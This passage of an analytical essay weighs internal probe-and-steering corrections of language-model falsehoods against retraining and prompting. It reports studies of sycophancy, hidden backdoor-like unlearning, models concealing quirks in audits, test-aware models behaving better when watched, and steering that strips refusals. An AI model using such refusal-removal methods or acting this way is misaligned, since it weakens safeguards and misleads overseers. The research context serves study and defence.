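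These verdicts are harsher than the underlying results. Inference-Time Intervention raised Gemma-7B's accuracy on the refusal test from 32 to 74 percent but still failed the control gate, which also requires a minimum final score and a minimum level of stability. The hardest robustness test rewrote prompts in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Scores fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing between two options, but this may only mean that small models read Base64 badly.

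Changing the model's role in the prompt is a more realistic test. On questions about hallucination, Inference-Time Intervention raised the average probability that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to the desired answer from 59 to 83 percent. With a different role, that probability was 68 percent, so most of the improvement depended on the original wording.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Ding and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, where a model just has to choose one option. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that such questions can fail to reveal severe damage. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as "evil" and "humorous", and at high strengths the models' written text became incoherent. Yet their MMLU scores stayed within 0.5 percent of normal for every persona but one. Steering just three attention heads instead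 of the whole residual stream kept the text more coherent. But those heads mainly control style and have little effect on facts, so developers would need to find different ones to correct for truth.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried to limit the damage. For seven behaviours in four models, Raj chose the strongest intervention that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 interventions still worked and stayed within the limit, but only 9 of 24 did with a 1-point limit. Part of the problem at 1 point is measurement, since even 1,500 questions can't reliably show that a loss is so small. But a highly accurate model needs a limit about that strict.

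Interventions that Raj selected under the 3-point limit lost an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, where the models had to write out their working. The test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 results were statistically clear, but the average is hard to dismiss. It also weakens Siu and colleagues' finding that steering has almost no effect on reasoning, because their main reasoning tests were multiple-choice. KAPPA's small loss on the same problems in free text also suggests that interventions can harm written-out reasoning.

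The intended effect can disappear in written answers as well. Raj had a judge rate written replies for hallucination from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with it, whether the steering was meant to increase hallucination or reduce it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found instead that published steering vectors for hallucination worked on both multiple-choice and written answers, while those for refusal had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and none on written ones. *Where to Steer* (2026), which picks a different layer for each input, reports steering on open-ended TruthfulQA questions without any meaningful loss of fluency or coherence. So damage to written text is avoidable, but a developer can't tell from a multiple-choice score whether a particular correction has avoided it.

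### Tests before release

A developer should choose the layer, strength and trigger using one set of questions and test them on another. Raj never retuned a setting after it failed, and developers should do the same, because adjusting a correction until it passes turns the test questions into training data.

The results should show how many wrong answers the correction fixed, how many right answers it spoiled and how many wrong answers it replaced with different wrong ones. They should give the spoiled answers both as a percentage of all right answers and as a percentage of the right answers the correction was applied to. In Phi-3.5-mini, these were 20 and 56 percent. If a correction spoils none of n right answers, the true rate of spoiling could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 2 percent therefore takes at least 150 right answers, and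 more if the correction spoils any of them.

Every result needs a comparison with a random push of the same size. Li and Li's correction gained 12 decisions on Mistral-7B, fewer than the 29 that random pushes gained on average. The developer should also compare the correction with a shift in the output scores and with a plain prompt, since either would be simpler to maintain.

The test material should resemble what users will see, so it should include full written answers, worked calculations, every supported language and the product's real system prompts. Someone has to read a sample of the replies to check that they are coherent. Forecasts can help decide which other behaviours to examine first, but refusals, flattery and political slant should always be tested because they changed so unpredictably in Siu and colleagues' experiments.

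If the steering strength varies from question to question, the tests have to cover its whole range, including rare high values. If the product already uses steering for another purpose, such as tone, the developer should test the two vectors together, because Hewitt's two vectors each worked alone but had an unrelated effect when added.

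## Which gaps should a developer close?

A correction can pass all of these tests and still be a mistake. Sometimes a model's answer differs from its internal signal because the model was trained to withhold something or because the user asked for a story, so a developer has to decide which gaps are faults.

### The argument for a duty

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators would judge feasibility from the information the system had, the abilities of AI systems at the time and the standards of evidence in the field. They would not consider why the system made the statement.

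This seems to give the developer in the Volvo case a duty to act. Developers should not release systems that state negligent falsehoods, and the probe's score of 0.024 for "BMW" made it possible to recognise that the answer was probably false. A developer who has that probe and lets the model answer "BMW" looks like a clinic that has a patient's test result and reports a different one.

That comparison is only fair if the signal is reliable. Suppose a model is right with frequency a, and the signal flags a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The chance that a flagged answer is false is

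(1 − a)d / [(1 − a)d + af]

Suppose the signal flags 70 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, 82 percent of its flagged answers are wrong, but if it is right 95 percent of the time, only 27 percent are. The signal is therefore a strong reason to intervene in the less accurate model and a much weaker reason to intervene in the more accurate one.

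Even 27 percent may be too high. Evans and colleagues point out that a statement can be more than 50 percent likely to be true and still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than is warranted. "Probably BMW" might be acceptable when "BMW" alone would not be. The acceptable risk also depends on the subject, and is lower for drug doses than for buses.

A developer that avoids building a probe so that it has no warnings to ignore can still be negligent, because the standard compares its system with other AI systems of its time. If current systems generally identify the maker of the B58 correctly, "BMW" is a negligent answer whatever the model's hidden states contain. Once one developer shows that a probe can catch a certain kind of error with little compute, others will find it hard to argue that they could not have caught it. This applies only to the kinds of question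 on which the probe has been shown to work, because probes often fail on new tasks and have trouble detecting confident errors about well-known subjects.

Where the argument succeeds, it still does not require internal correction. The standard almost never requires a system to reveal anything, because the system can always stay silent. The developer can comply by having the model admit that it is unsure, without getting it to answer "Volvo Buses". Correction can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and the developer is responsible for those new falsehoods.

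Ignoring the reason for a false statement makes the standard easier to enforce. But a developer choosing a remedy needs to know the reason, because it determines whether the model should give the correct answer.

### A right answer that won't come out

Some gaps benefit nobody, such as one Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in 2026. During training, the model was solving a geometry problem and reached the equation −½S = −12, where S is the area of a triangle. It repeatedly worked out that S = 24 but kept writing 48. It commented "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later "I think a demon has possessed me". Its final reply showed the correct calculation and then gave the area as 48.

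This is another case of answer thrashing, which often occurred on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. Here, training had mistakenly given the model a higher reward for answering 48.

The internal evidence also pointed to the wrong answer. Anthropic traced the "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. It also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes hidden states in words, to a token in that statement, and the description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". A developer's incorrect label had produced internal signals that could be mistaken for knowledge, and a correction based on them would have reinforced the error. The model's written working was a better guide than these readings. However, neither reading came from a correctness probe, which might have favoured 24 once the model had done the calculation.

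Thrashing also has causes other than wrong labels. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports thrashing over variable names in code and suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause it. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01 percent of that model's training transcripts, about 70 percent less often than in Opus 4.6, and expects it to be negligible in real use. The gap that is easiest to justify closing is therefore one that users should rarely encounter.

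Anthropic also treats thrashing as a possible welfare problem, although it is unsure whether the concept of welfare applies to its models. Across 40 examples from Mythos Preview, internal representations of stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong answer and returned to normal when the model recovered. In an interview before release, Opus 4.6 said that a conflict between what a model computes and what it is compelled to do was a plausible source of bad experience. If that concern is sound, it is also a reason not to use steering to force an answer that contradicts the model's own reasoning.

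### A wrong answer in place of a refusal

Closing a gap can also undo a safeguard, as Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got only 62 right (48.1 percent).

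The right answer was still readable inside the model. A feature that normally marks the correct option was still more active on that option than on the wrong one in 93 percent of cases. The failure came in the next step, where certain attention heads find the marked option and carry its letter forward.

A head takes more from an earlier token when the "query" at the current position better matches the "key" at that token. Under harm pressure, the query contained a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", because it is usually active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature weakened the match with keys containing features that mark harmful text, so the heads attended less to that text. It had almost no direct interaction with the correct-answer feature. Making the wrong option look more harmful to the model raised accuracy to 81 percent,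 so the heads seem to attend less to whichever option looks more harmful.

Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93 percent, a gain of 58 right answers. Those answers go to people who have just announced a harmful purpose, which an accuracy score does not reflect. A general truth correction could have the same effect by accident, so developers should test it on such requests and count each newly correct answer as a failure.

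A separate question is whether a false answer is an acceptable way to withhold the true one. One argument for it is that a malicious user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a plausible wrong answer may waste time on it. But Haiku still gave such users the right answer almost half the time. Always giving the wrong answer would be no better, because with only two options, anyone who knew the model did this could work out the right one.

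False answers also endanger honest users, because any system that looks for harmful intent will sometimes misjudge people. A nurse who asks about overdoses and gets a refusal can look the answer up, but one who gets a wrong number may act on it. The standard of Evans and colleagues also counts against false answers, since the model could have declined.

Haiku's false answers were probably not a strategy. A model that was deliberately deceiving users would score close to zero on these questions, but Haiku scored 48 percent, about what guessing would give. Goel and colleagues found that the heads paid similar attention to both options, with the wrong one often slightly ahead. A similar mechanism was active when a user asked for help with a fake invoice, but there the model openly offered a template for a legitimate one. The false answers may occur because a question that allows only two replies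 triggers a mechanism for open refusal. If so, the developer should make the model refuse openly, which removes the falsehood and keeps the safeguard.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia may still agree with a user who says it is Sydney. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates this kind of agreement from praise and from justified agreement. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false, and tests only questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally.

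Researchers disagree about what happens to the right answer when a model gives in to a user. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and ranked each model's attention heads twice, first by how much their output differed between true and false statements, then by how much it differed between users' correct and incorrect opinions. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40 to 87 percent, depending on the model. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 percent but left its accuracy in judging facts about the same (69 and 70 percent). Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway.

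The stable accuracy is less informative for some other models. Qwen3-8B scored 50 percent before and after, which is what guessing would give on a balanced true-or-false test.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) gives a different account. It measured, at each layer, which answer the model would give if it stopped there. When the prompt contained no user opinion, the model preferred the right answer in the middle and later layers, starting around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, the model never strongly preferred the right answer.

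In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions that the models answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong option. They then copied hidden states, one layer at a time, from the run without the suggestion into the run with it, to see which layers restored the right answer.

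In Llama-3.1-8B, a small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion to the end of the prompt around layer 12, several layers before the model retrieved an answer. The later heads that normally retrieve the right answer then retrieved the user's answer instead. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion.

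Both accounts may be right, since a model could register that the user's claim is false without retrieving the true answer. If the model has retrieved the right answer but overrides it, a correction can use that answer. But if the user's opinion has disrupted retrieval, there may be no right answer to use, and the developer has to block the opinion's influence earlier.

Blocking users' opinions can make a model's answers worse, but this experiment could not measure that because the user was always wrong. Real users are often right, especially about their own work or about events after the model's training. If users who object are right 90 percent of the time, a model that ignored them would do worse than one that always gave in. Developers should therefore test a sycophancy correction on users who are right as well as on users who are wrong.

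Developers also need to test different kinds of pressure. When users described their preferred answer in other words, or proposed it only after the model had answered, eight of the ten most influential early attention heads were the same as before. When users asked "Are you sure?", only four were. Some of the other heads appeared to suppress the model's original, correct answer, so blocking the user's opinion may not help in that case.

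Sycophancy is visible in some models' text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared probes with text-based detection in reasoning models. Probes did 15.2 percent better on a model based on Llama, but text-based detection did 8.7 percent better on Falcon-H1R. Hidden states could also be used to estimate how strongly a model was leaning towards the user's wrong answer, explaining 74 percent of the variation in the best case and 48 percent in the smallest model. A developer could use this estimate to intervene only when the lean is strong.

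The case for closing the gap is strongest for sycophantic agreement. The user has asked a factual question, the model can answer it, and closing the gap would not weaken a safeguard.

### Falsehoods the user asked for

In fiction and role-play, the gap is part of the request. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on how its models work internally, describes Claude 3.5 Haiku playing a preschool child. The role strengthened the model's "I don't know" feature on a question it could normally answer. Forcing the model to give the right answer would break the role-play. Similarly, a teacher who asks for three wrong options for a quiz doesn't want them corrected.

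An internal correction is likely to interfere with requests to play a historical character. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model's truth signal barely moves when the model plays such a character. If a model playing Darwin says the aether exists, the signal will still mark the claim as false.

The test is whether the reader knows that the statement is fiction. If the user steps out of the story and asks whether light really travels through an aether, the gap should close. If a company gives its shopping assistant a persona that makes false claims about a product, those claims are falsehoods whatever the company's instructions call them, because the customer has not asked for a story.

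### Whose labels count as true?

One objection to internal correction is that the developer chooses the labels a probe learns from, so the correction makes the model state the developer's opinions as fact.

Research on censorship confirms that the technique itself does not prevent this. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found a direction in several open models that runs from complying to refusing. (This is David Evans, not the Owain Evans of *Truthful AI*.) Their method removes this direction from the hidden state, as Ghosh did with the truth direction, then adds the steering vector at a chosen strength, λ.

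The same vector lowered Gemma-2B's average probability of refusing harmful requests from 94 to 2 percent at λ = −1 and raised its probability of refusing harmless ones from 1 to 100 percent at λ = 1.

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed political refusals from a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters but kept its refusals of harmful requests. They could also add refusals on chosen topics. They used another model as a judge to identify political refusals, and it counted evasive or government-aligned answers as refusals too. The method can therefore separate censorship from safety only after someone has decided which answers count as censorship and which count as safety.

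On factual questions, however, the developer's labels may matter less than the objection assumes. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They trained the smaller model to be honest on unrelated topics, then asked it each test question ten times. The share of relevant facts that appeared in its answers rose from 26 to 73 percent. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have known those facts.

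They trained their probes on equally uncontroversial material, such as a sentence about blue whales that followed an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate. The probes still detected many of the false political answers. A developer can therefore train a probe on undisputed facts and use it to detect false answers about facts that a government denies.

Testing the signal still requires someone to decide which answers count as correct. Casademunt and colleagues used more than 1,500 facts that GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, had mentioned in at least 3 of 20 answers and a Google model had then confirmed. This is a reasonable shortcut for well-documented events, but it would miss any error the two models share.

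Other questions have no agreed answer. In one example from Cyberey and Evans, a model asked about Taiwan's independence first gave the Chinese government's position. With steering at λ = −0.5, it acknowledged that the matter was complex, and at λ = −1.5 it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. Cyberey and Evans present this steering as a way to counter censorship. But Taiwan's status is a political dispute, so stronger steering may only have replaced one position with another, and the experiment doesn't show which of the three replies, if any, was what the model "knew".

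For unsettled questions, Evans and colleagues suggest judging how confident a statement is, not which side it takes. Stating without qualification that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment could be negligent, but it would not be if the system also described the disagreement fairly. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They want to allow unconventional views because they fear that political interests could capture whoever judges what is true. A developer who follows this advice would correct overconfidence on contested questions without changing the model's conclusions.

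The same standard, a rule against negligent falsehoods, also applies to censorship. Cyberey and Evans observe that whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the observer's values, but developers can follow the rule without settling that question. It would let a provider's model decline to discuss Tiananmen but not deny what happened there, just as it would let Haiku refuse a dangerous question but not answer it falsely. A model that stays silent about a massacre still helps the censor, so the rule prevents only part of the harm.

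Cyberey and Evans also reply to the objection about labels, arguing that providers unavoidably impose values on their users because no objective standard exists for what content is harmful. The Qwen models learned to censor through training, without steering. A developer who leaves the models' false answers alone keeps someone else's choices in place, which isn't neutral either.

This reply is right about training, but steering can still do harm. A provider can change steering faster than a model's weights and vary it more easily between users. Cyberey and Evans imagine a provider that steers towards refusal for children and towards compliance for business customers. The same system could give people in two countries different accounts of the same event. If the steering runs only on the provider's servers, inspecting the model's published weights won't reveal it, which strengthens the case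 for telling users about it.

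## Does an internal correction fix the model or hide the fault?

A correction that runs on a provider's servers doesn't change the model's weights. Even if a developer manages to correct "BMW" to "Volvo Buses" in every conversation, anyone who runs the model without the correction will still get "BMW". A critic could fairly say that the developer has hidden the fault instead of fixing it.

The charge that an internal correction hides the fault combines three claims: that the fault comes back wherever the correction is missing or fails, that tests on the corrected model no longer reveal it, and that a working patch gives the developer less reason to look for the cause.

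### What would support the charge?

If a correction leaves the weights alone, the fault will return once someone switches the correction off. Developers need to measure how often users get uncorrected answers in practice. Another company may run a copy of the model without the correction, or the correction may be too weak for an unusual prompt. Ding and colleagues found that a new role in the prompt can undo most of a correction's benefit.

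Supporting the claim about tests requires a model that does well in tests with the correction on but still has the fault in situations the tests didn't cover. Showing that the fault returns without the correction isn't enough, since a developer can run every test with and without it.

The claim about motive concerns developers, so experiments on models can't settle it. Company records could, if they showed that teams stop investigating once a patch ships. Lindsey (2026) gives some indirect evidence in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of models, now prioritises finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because of a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A patch that had prevented those incidents would also have removed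 that reason to investigate, but this doesn't show that the team would have stopped looking.

### Replies to the charge

Users deal with a whole system, which usually includes a system prompt and filters as well as the model, so if the system answers correctly, they get the right answer whatever the weights alone would have produced. This argument is good for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but poor for Gemma 2 9B, the model in the Volvo case, because anyone can download it and run it without the correction.

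A correction is also easy to reverse. If it starts to spoil right answers, the developer can switch it off at once, whereas undoing a round of retraining means returning to the old weights and losing any other improvements the retraining made. Being able to switch the correction off also lets the developer run each test with and without it, and doing so would address most of the worry about tests.

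Internal correction also doesn't train the model on the probe's signal, so the model has no opportunity to learn to make errors that the probe can't detect.

Finally, the system can log every question on which the signal and the answer disagree, which would give developers a partial record of the fault. On the logic test, the 4B model's log would include 52 errors but omit another 30 that the model and the probe both made. If those 30 are mostly confident misconceptions, as Cheang and colleagues' results on facts would suggest, a developer who investigates only the log will never study the errors that probes are worst at detecting.

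### The same change, inside or outside the weights

The charge assumes that changing a model's weights repairs it, while changing its hidden states only patches it. For the simplest kind of steering, this distinction makes no difference to the model's behaviour. Many parts of a network multiply their input h by a matrix of weights W and add a fixed list of numbers b, called the bias. If a developer then adds a steering vector v, the result is

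Wh + b + v = Wh + (b + v)

Suppose Wh is (2, 3), the bias is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (0, 3). Steering gives (3, 3) + (0, 3) = (3, 6). A developer who instead stores (1, 3) as the new bias gets (2, 3) + (1, 3) = (3, 6). The two models will give the same answers to every question, including the wrong answers.

Storing the vector in the weights has one practical advantage. Every copy of the model then includes the correction, though the correction can still fail.

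A new bias term can replace only a constant push that applies to every token, so it can't reproduce KAPPA, whose push depends on the question. A larger change to the weights can reproduce some pushes that vary in strength, including the one used in a much-discussed experiment.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, better at mathematics without training it. The small model tended to get stuck repeating the same few lines. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the small model's weights, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Takehi and colleagues call this "native" weight editing and expect language models to take over the optimisation of neural networks.

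Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, reply that Astra had rediscovered activation steering. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the algebra. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It took the difference between the two versions' average hidden states and scaled it to length 1 to get a "loop direction" u.

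Astra then edited the matrix W that produces a layer's output. That output is a sum of W's columns, each multiplied by one of the layer's internal activations h. The edit changed each selected column w to

w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the column no longer pushes the hidden state towards looping at all. Astra chose α = 6, so a column that used to push by +1 now pushes by −5. Every column changes by some multiple of u. If s is the list of those multiples, the edited layer computes

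(W + usᵀ)h = Wh + (s·h)u

The last term steers the model by adding the fixed direction u to the hidden state, with a strength s·h that depends on which of the edited columns are active. Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the result further by keeping Astra's direction and training the list that sets the strength.

Ordinary weights already work much like steering vectors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the text. So we can infer little about whether a change is a repair from the fact that it is in the weights.

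Astra's edit seems to be partly a patch and partly a repair. It also raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 21 to 62 percent, which suggests that it addressed a general problem. Removing the push towards looping from every column of two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9 to 33 percent, while tripling the change raised it to 48 percent. If those layers were the only source of the looping, removing their push should have been enough, so the larger change was probably compensating for looping that began elsewhere in the network. After the final edit, a third of the answers to MATH-500 still reached the length limit, down from 93 percent.

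The edit also could not supply a missing ability. Astra made no meaningful improvement on Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that rarely loops.

### Training can hide things too

Developers sometimes use unlearning, which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. On the critic's view, unlearning should be a real fix because it changes the weights.

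凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, explains how Shone and Dunlap could tell that some unlearned models still had the knowledge. In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D on 1,987 questions about cybersecurity. Some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

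A bad ranking would not have proved that the knowledge was gone, because something could have been disrupting the model's use of it. So the researchers also tried to undo the damage. In several models, they restored a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers moved back to first place.

In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of 18 facts, the number was between 44 and 273. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to have stored the answers to many different questions, and it is more plausible that they were suppressing those answers.

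Two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, had in effect trained models to steer themselves away from the answers. Questions about cybersecurity shifted these models' hidden states in one common direction. When the researchers removed that direction, much as Ghosh removed the truth direction, and changed nothing else, the share of questions where the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

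Four other methods let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it shortly before the output. They made neurons that are active on all kinds of text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, or hundreds of times in one case. The methods that looked best on the usual test worked more like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. In this case, text about cybersecurity triggered the behaviour, which scrambled the model's internal computation.

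Researchers can find hidden knowledge without looking inside a model. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which researchers reworded questions and used strategic prompts on models that had passed standard tests of forgetting. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), they recovered the supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests.

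These results show that a good score after a change to the weights is no better proof of a repair than a good score under steering. They don't show that retraining a model to give right answers hides its faults in the same way. A model can learn to answer "Volvo Buses" without forgetting that BMW makes an engine called the B58.

### Steering a misaligned model back to honesty

A harder test for steering is a model that training has made worse in many ways at once. In 2026, researchers tried to restore such models by steering them towards honesty. They wrote 50 scenarios and had Llama-3.3-70B respond to each under a benign system prompt and under a malicious one. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden states from the two conditions, which gave them a direction to steer in and a boundary between honest and dishonest states.

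The researchers compared constant steering with two methods that act only on tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moves each token to a fixed target on the honest side. The other mirrors each token across the boundary, so tokens farther from the boundary move farther.

With a system prompt instructing it to lie, the model scored 53.6 percent for honesty on MASK. The target method raised this to 81.2 percent, constant steering to 77.1 percent and mirroring to 75.5 percent. These gains are much larger than the effect Góral and colleagues found on smaller models with different steering directions.

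The researchers then used the direction they had found in the original model to steer a copy that had become broadly misaligned through different training, on risky financial advice.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty on MASK | Misaligned replies | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% | 98.7 |
| After training on risky advice | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| The same, steered to a target | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
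| The same, steered by mirroring | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

The steered models did far better than the original on honesty, but more than a fifth of their replies were still misaligned, while none of the original's were. A developer who had checked only honesty would have concluded that the model was fully repaired. This is good evidence for the critic's claim about tests, although it comes from a laboratory rather than a product in use.

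Some methods also had severe side effects. The researchers had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, where a 50 percent win rate would mean that steering did no harm. With honesty steering on Llama, the target method and constant steering each won only about 9 percent of the time, and mirroring won about 42 percent. The difference arose because many tokens in harmless text lie near the boundary or slightly on the wrong side of it. The target method moves those on the wrong side a long way, while mirroring moves them only slightly.

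The direction was more clearly useful for finding faults. On AuditBench, a benchmark of models trained to conceal a quirk, an automated investigator found the quirk 42 to 44 percent of the time without steering, and 83 to 91 percent of the time when it could steer the model towards honesty. The researchers were about 90 percent confident that the two selective methods work very well for audits before release, but only about 40 percent confident that such steering could run all the time without fresh calibration for each product.

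### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

An auditor can also use steering to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. Models sometimes detect tests, and they may behave better as a result, which could hide a fault. Anthropic looked into this before it released Claude Opus 4.6.

The researchers recorded the model's hidden states for pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI in a simulated test conversation and another describing an AI in a normal one. They used the difference as a vector for test awareness and steered the model against it. They limited the steering strength to a tenth of the typical size of a hidden state because much stronger steering produced strange output. As a control, they steered with vectors from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

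Steering against the vector from the test-conversation pair made Claude Opus 4.6 mention less often that it might be in a test. It also moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse. The steered model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects, and results on most other evaluations changed little.

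Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real conversations than its test results suggest. Or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. In that case, it would do the same with real users, and the steering disabled a working safeguard. Measuring the same internal signal during real attempts at misuse could help decide between the two. If the signal is just as strong there, the second explanation is more likely.

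This kind of steering doesn't have to be shipped, since it runs only during a test. It also makes the model's behaviour look worse, which gives developers a reason to investigate, so the critic's charge doesn't apply to it. But steering can create behaviour as well as reveal it, so its results need to be checked with another method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. When they used this method on Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods.

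### How to recognise a real fix

If it matters little where a change is stored, developers need better ways to tell whether it fixes the fault or only hides it. They can check whether they have found the cause, whether the change works on new tasks, and whether it lasts through further training.

Developers can target an internal correction properly when they know what causes the fault. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried in *Ghost Hunt* to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A general probe direction, built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

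As with KAPPA, a successful intervention doesn't by itself identify the cause. Goel and colleagues did more to find the cause of Haiku's wrong answers to users with harmful intentions. They tested several other explanations, including that the model believed the wrong answer was correct, before they suppressed the refusal feature and saw accuracy recover. Sometimes the cause is outside the model. When answer thrashing comes from a wrong answer key, the fix is to correct the key.

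Tools that look inside a model can make the search for causes much faster. Shone and Dunlap gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of modified models to audit, 58 of which had a hidden behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 40 percent of its audits when it had access only to the models' outputs, 61 percent when it could also push each model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75 percent when it could read the neurons as well. One of the models discussed Israeli food only when the date was 2027. No audit prompt mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs.

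Testing a model on new tasks shows whether a change fixed the general problem or only the developer's examples. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that does comparatively well on such tests. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and another to show the opposite. Subtracting one set of weight changes from the other gives a direction that developers can add to or subtract from the model's weights. Before it began to damage the model's general abilities, this edit often carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than activation steering did. So some weight changes achieve more than a steering vector, even though adding a constant vector to activations is the same as changing a bias.

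Further training is a hard test for unlearning. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that they could not have inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its original level, so most of the tested facts must still have been in the weights. Some removals are harder to undo than others, though. *Selective gradient masking*, an article on research from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a way of removing dangerous knowledge that takes seven times as much retraining to undo as traditional unlearning.

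A correction applied at run time also has to survive retraining, because the old vector must work on the new weights. The honesty direction still worked after training on risky advice, but the researchers were only about 60 percent confident that such vectors would survive realistic retraining. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, for example, the truth direction rotated. A push along the old direction would have a component along the new one of only 58 percent of its length. It would also have a component at right angles to the new direction, 81 percent of its length, whose effects nobody had tested.

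In the Volvo case, the developer would have to find out why "B58" leads the model to BMW, and whether the model makes the same mistake with other product names that two companies share. A correction that also works for those names, and still works after the next round of training, could reasonably be called a repair, even if it runs outside the weights.

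## Would retraining, prompting or a warning do better?

The simplest alternative to an internal correction is a better prompt, which needs no access to hidden states and is easy to withdraw. Adding four worked examples to the prompt fixed most of the errors made by the model that always said YES. In SteerScope, no steering method expressed a concept more strongly than a prompt did without causing more side effects. But nothing in those tests pushed the models towards falsehood, so models trained or told to deceive are a harder test for prompting.

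### Prompts and honesty training

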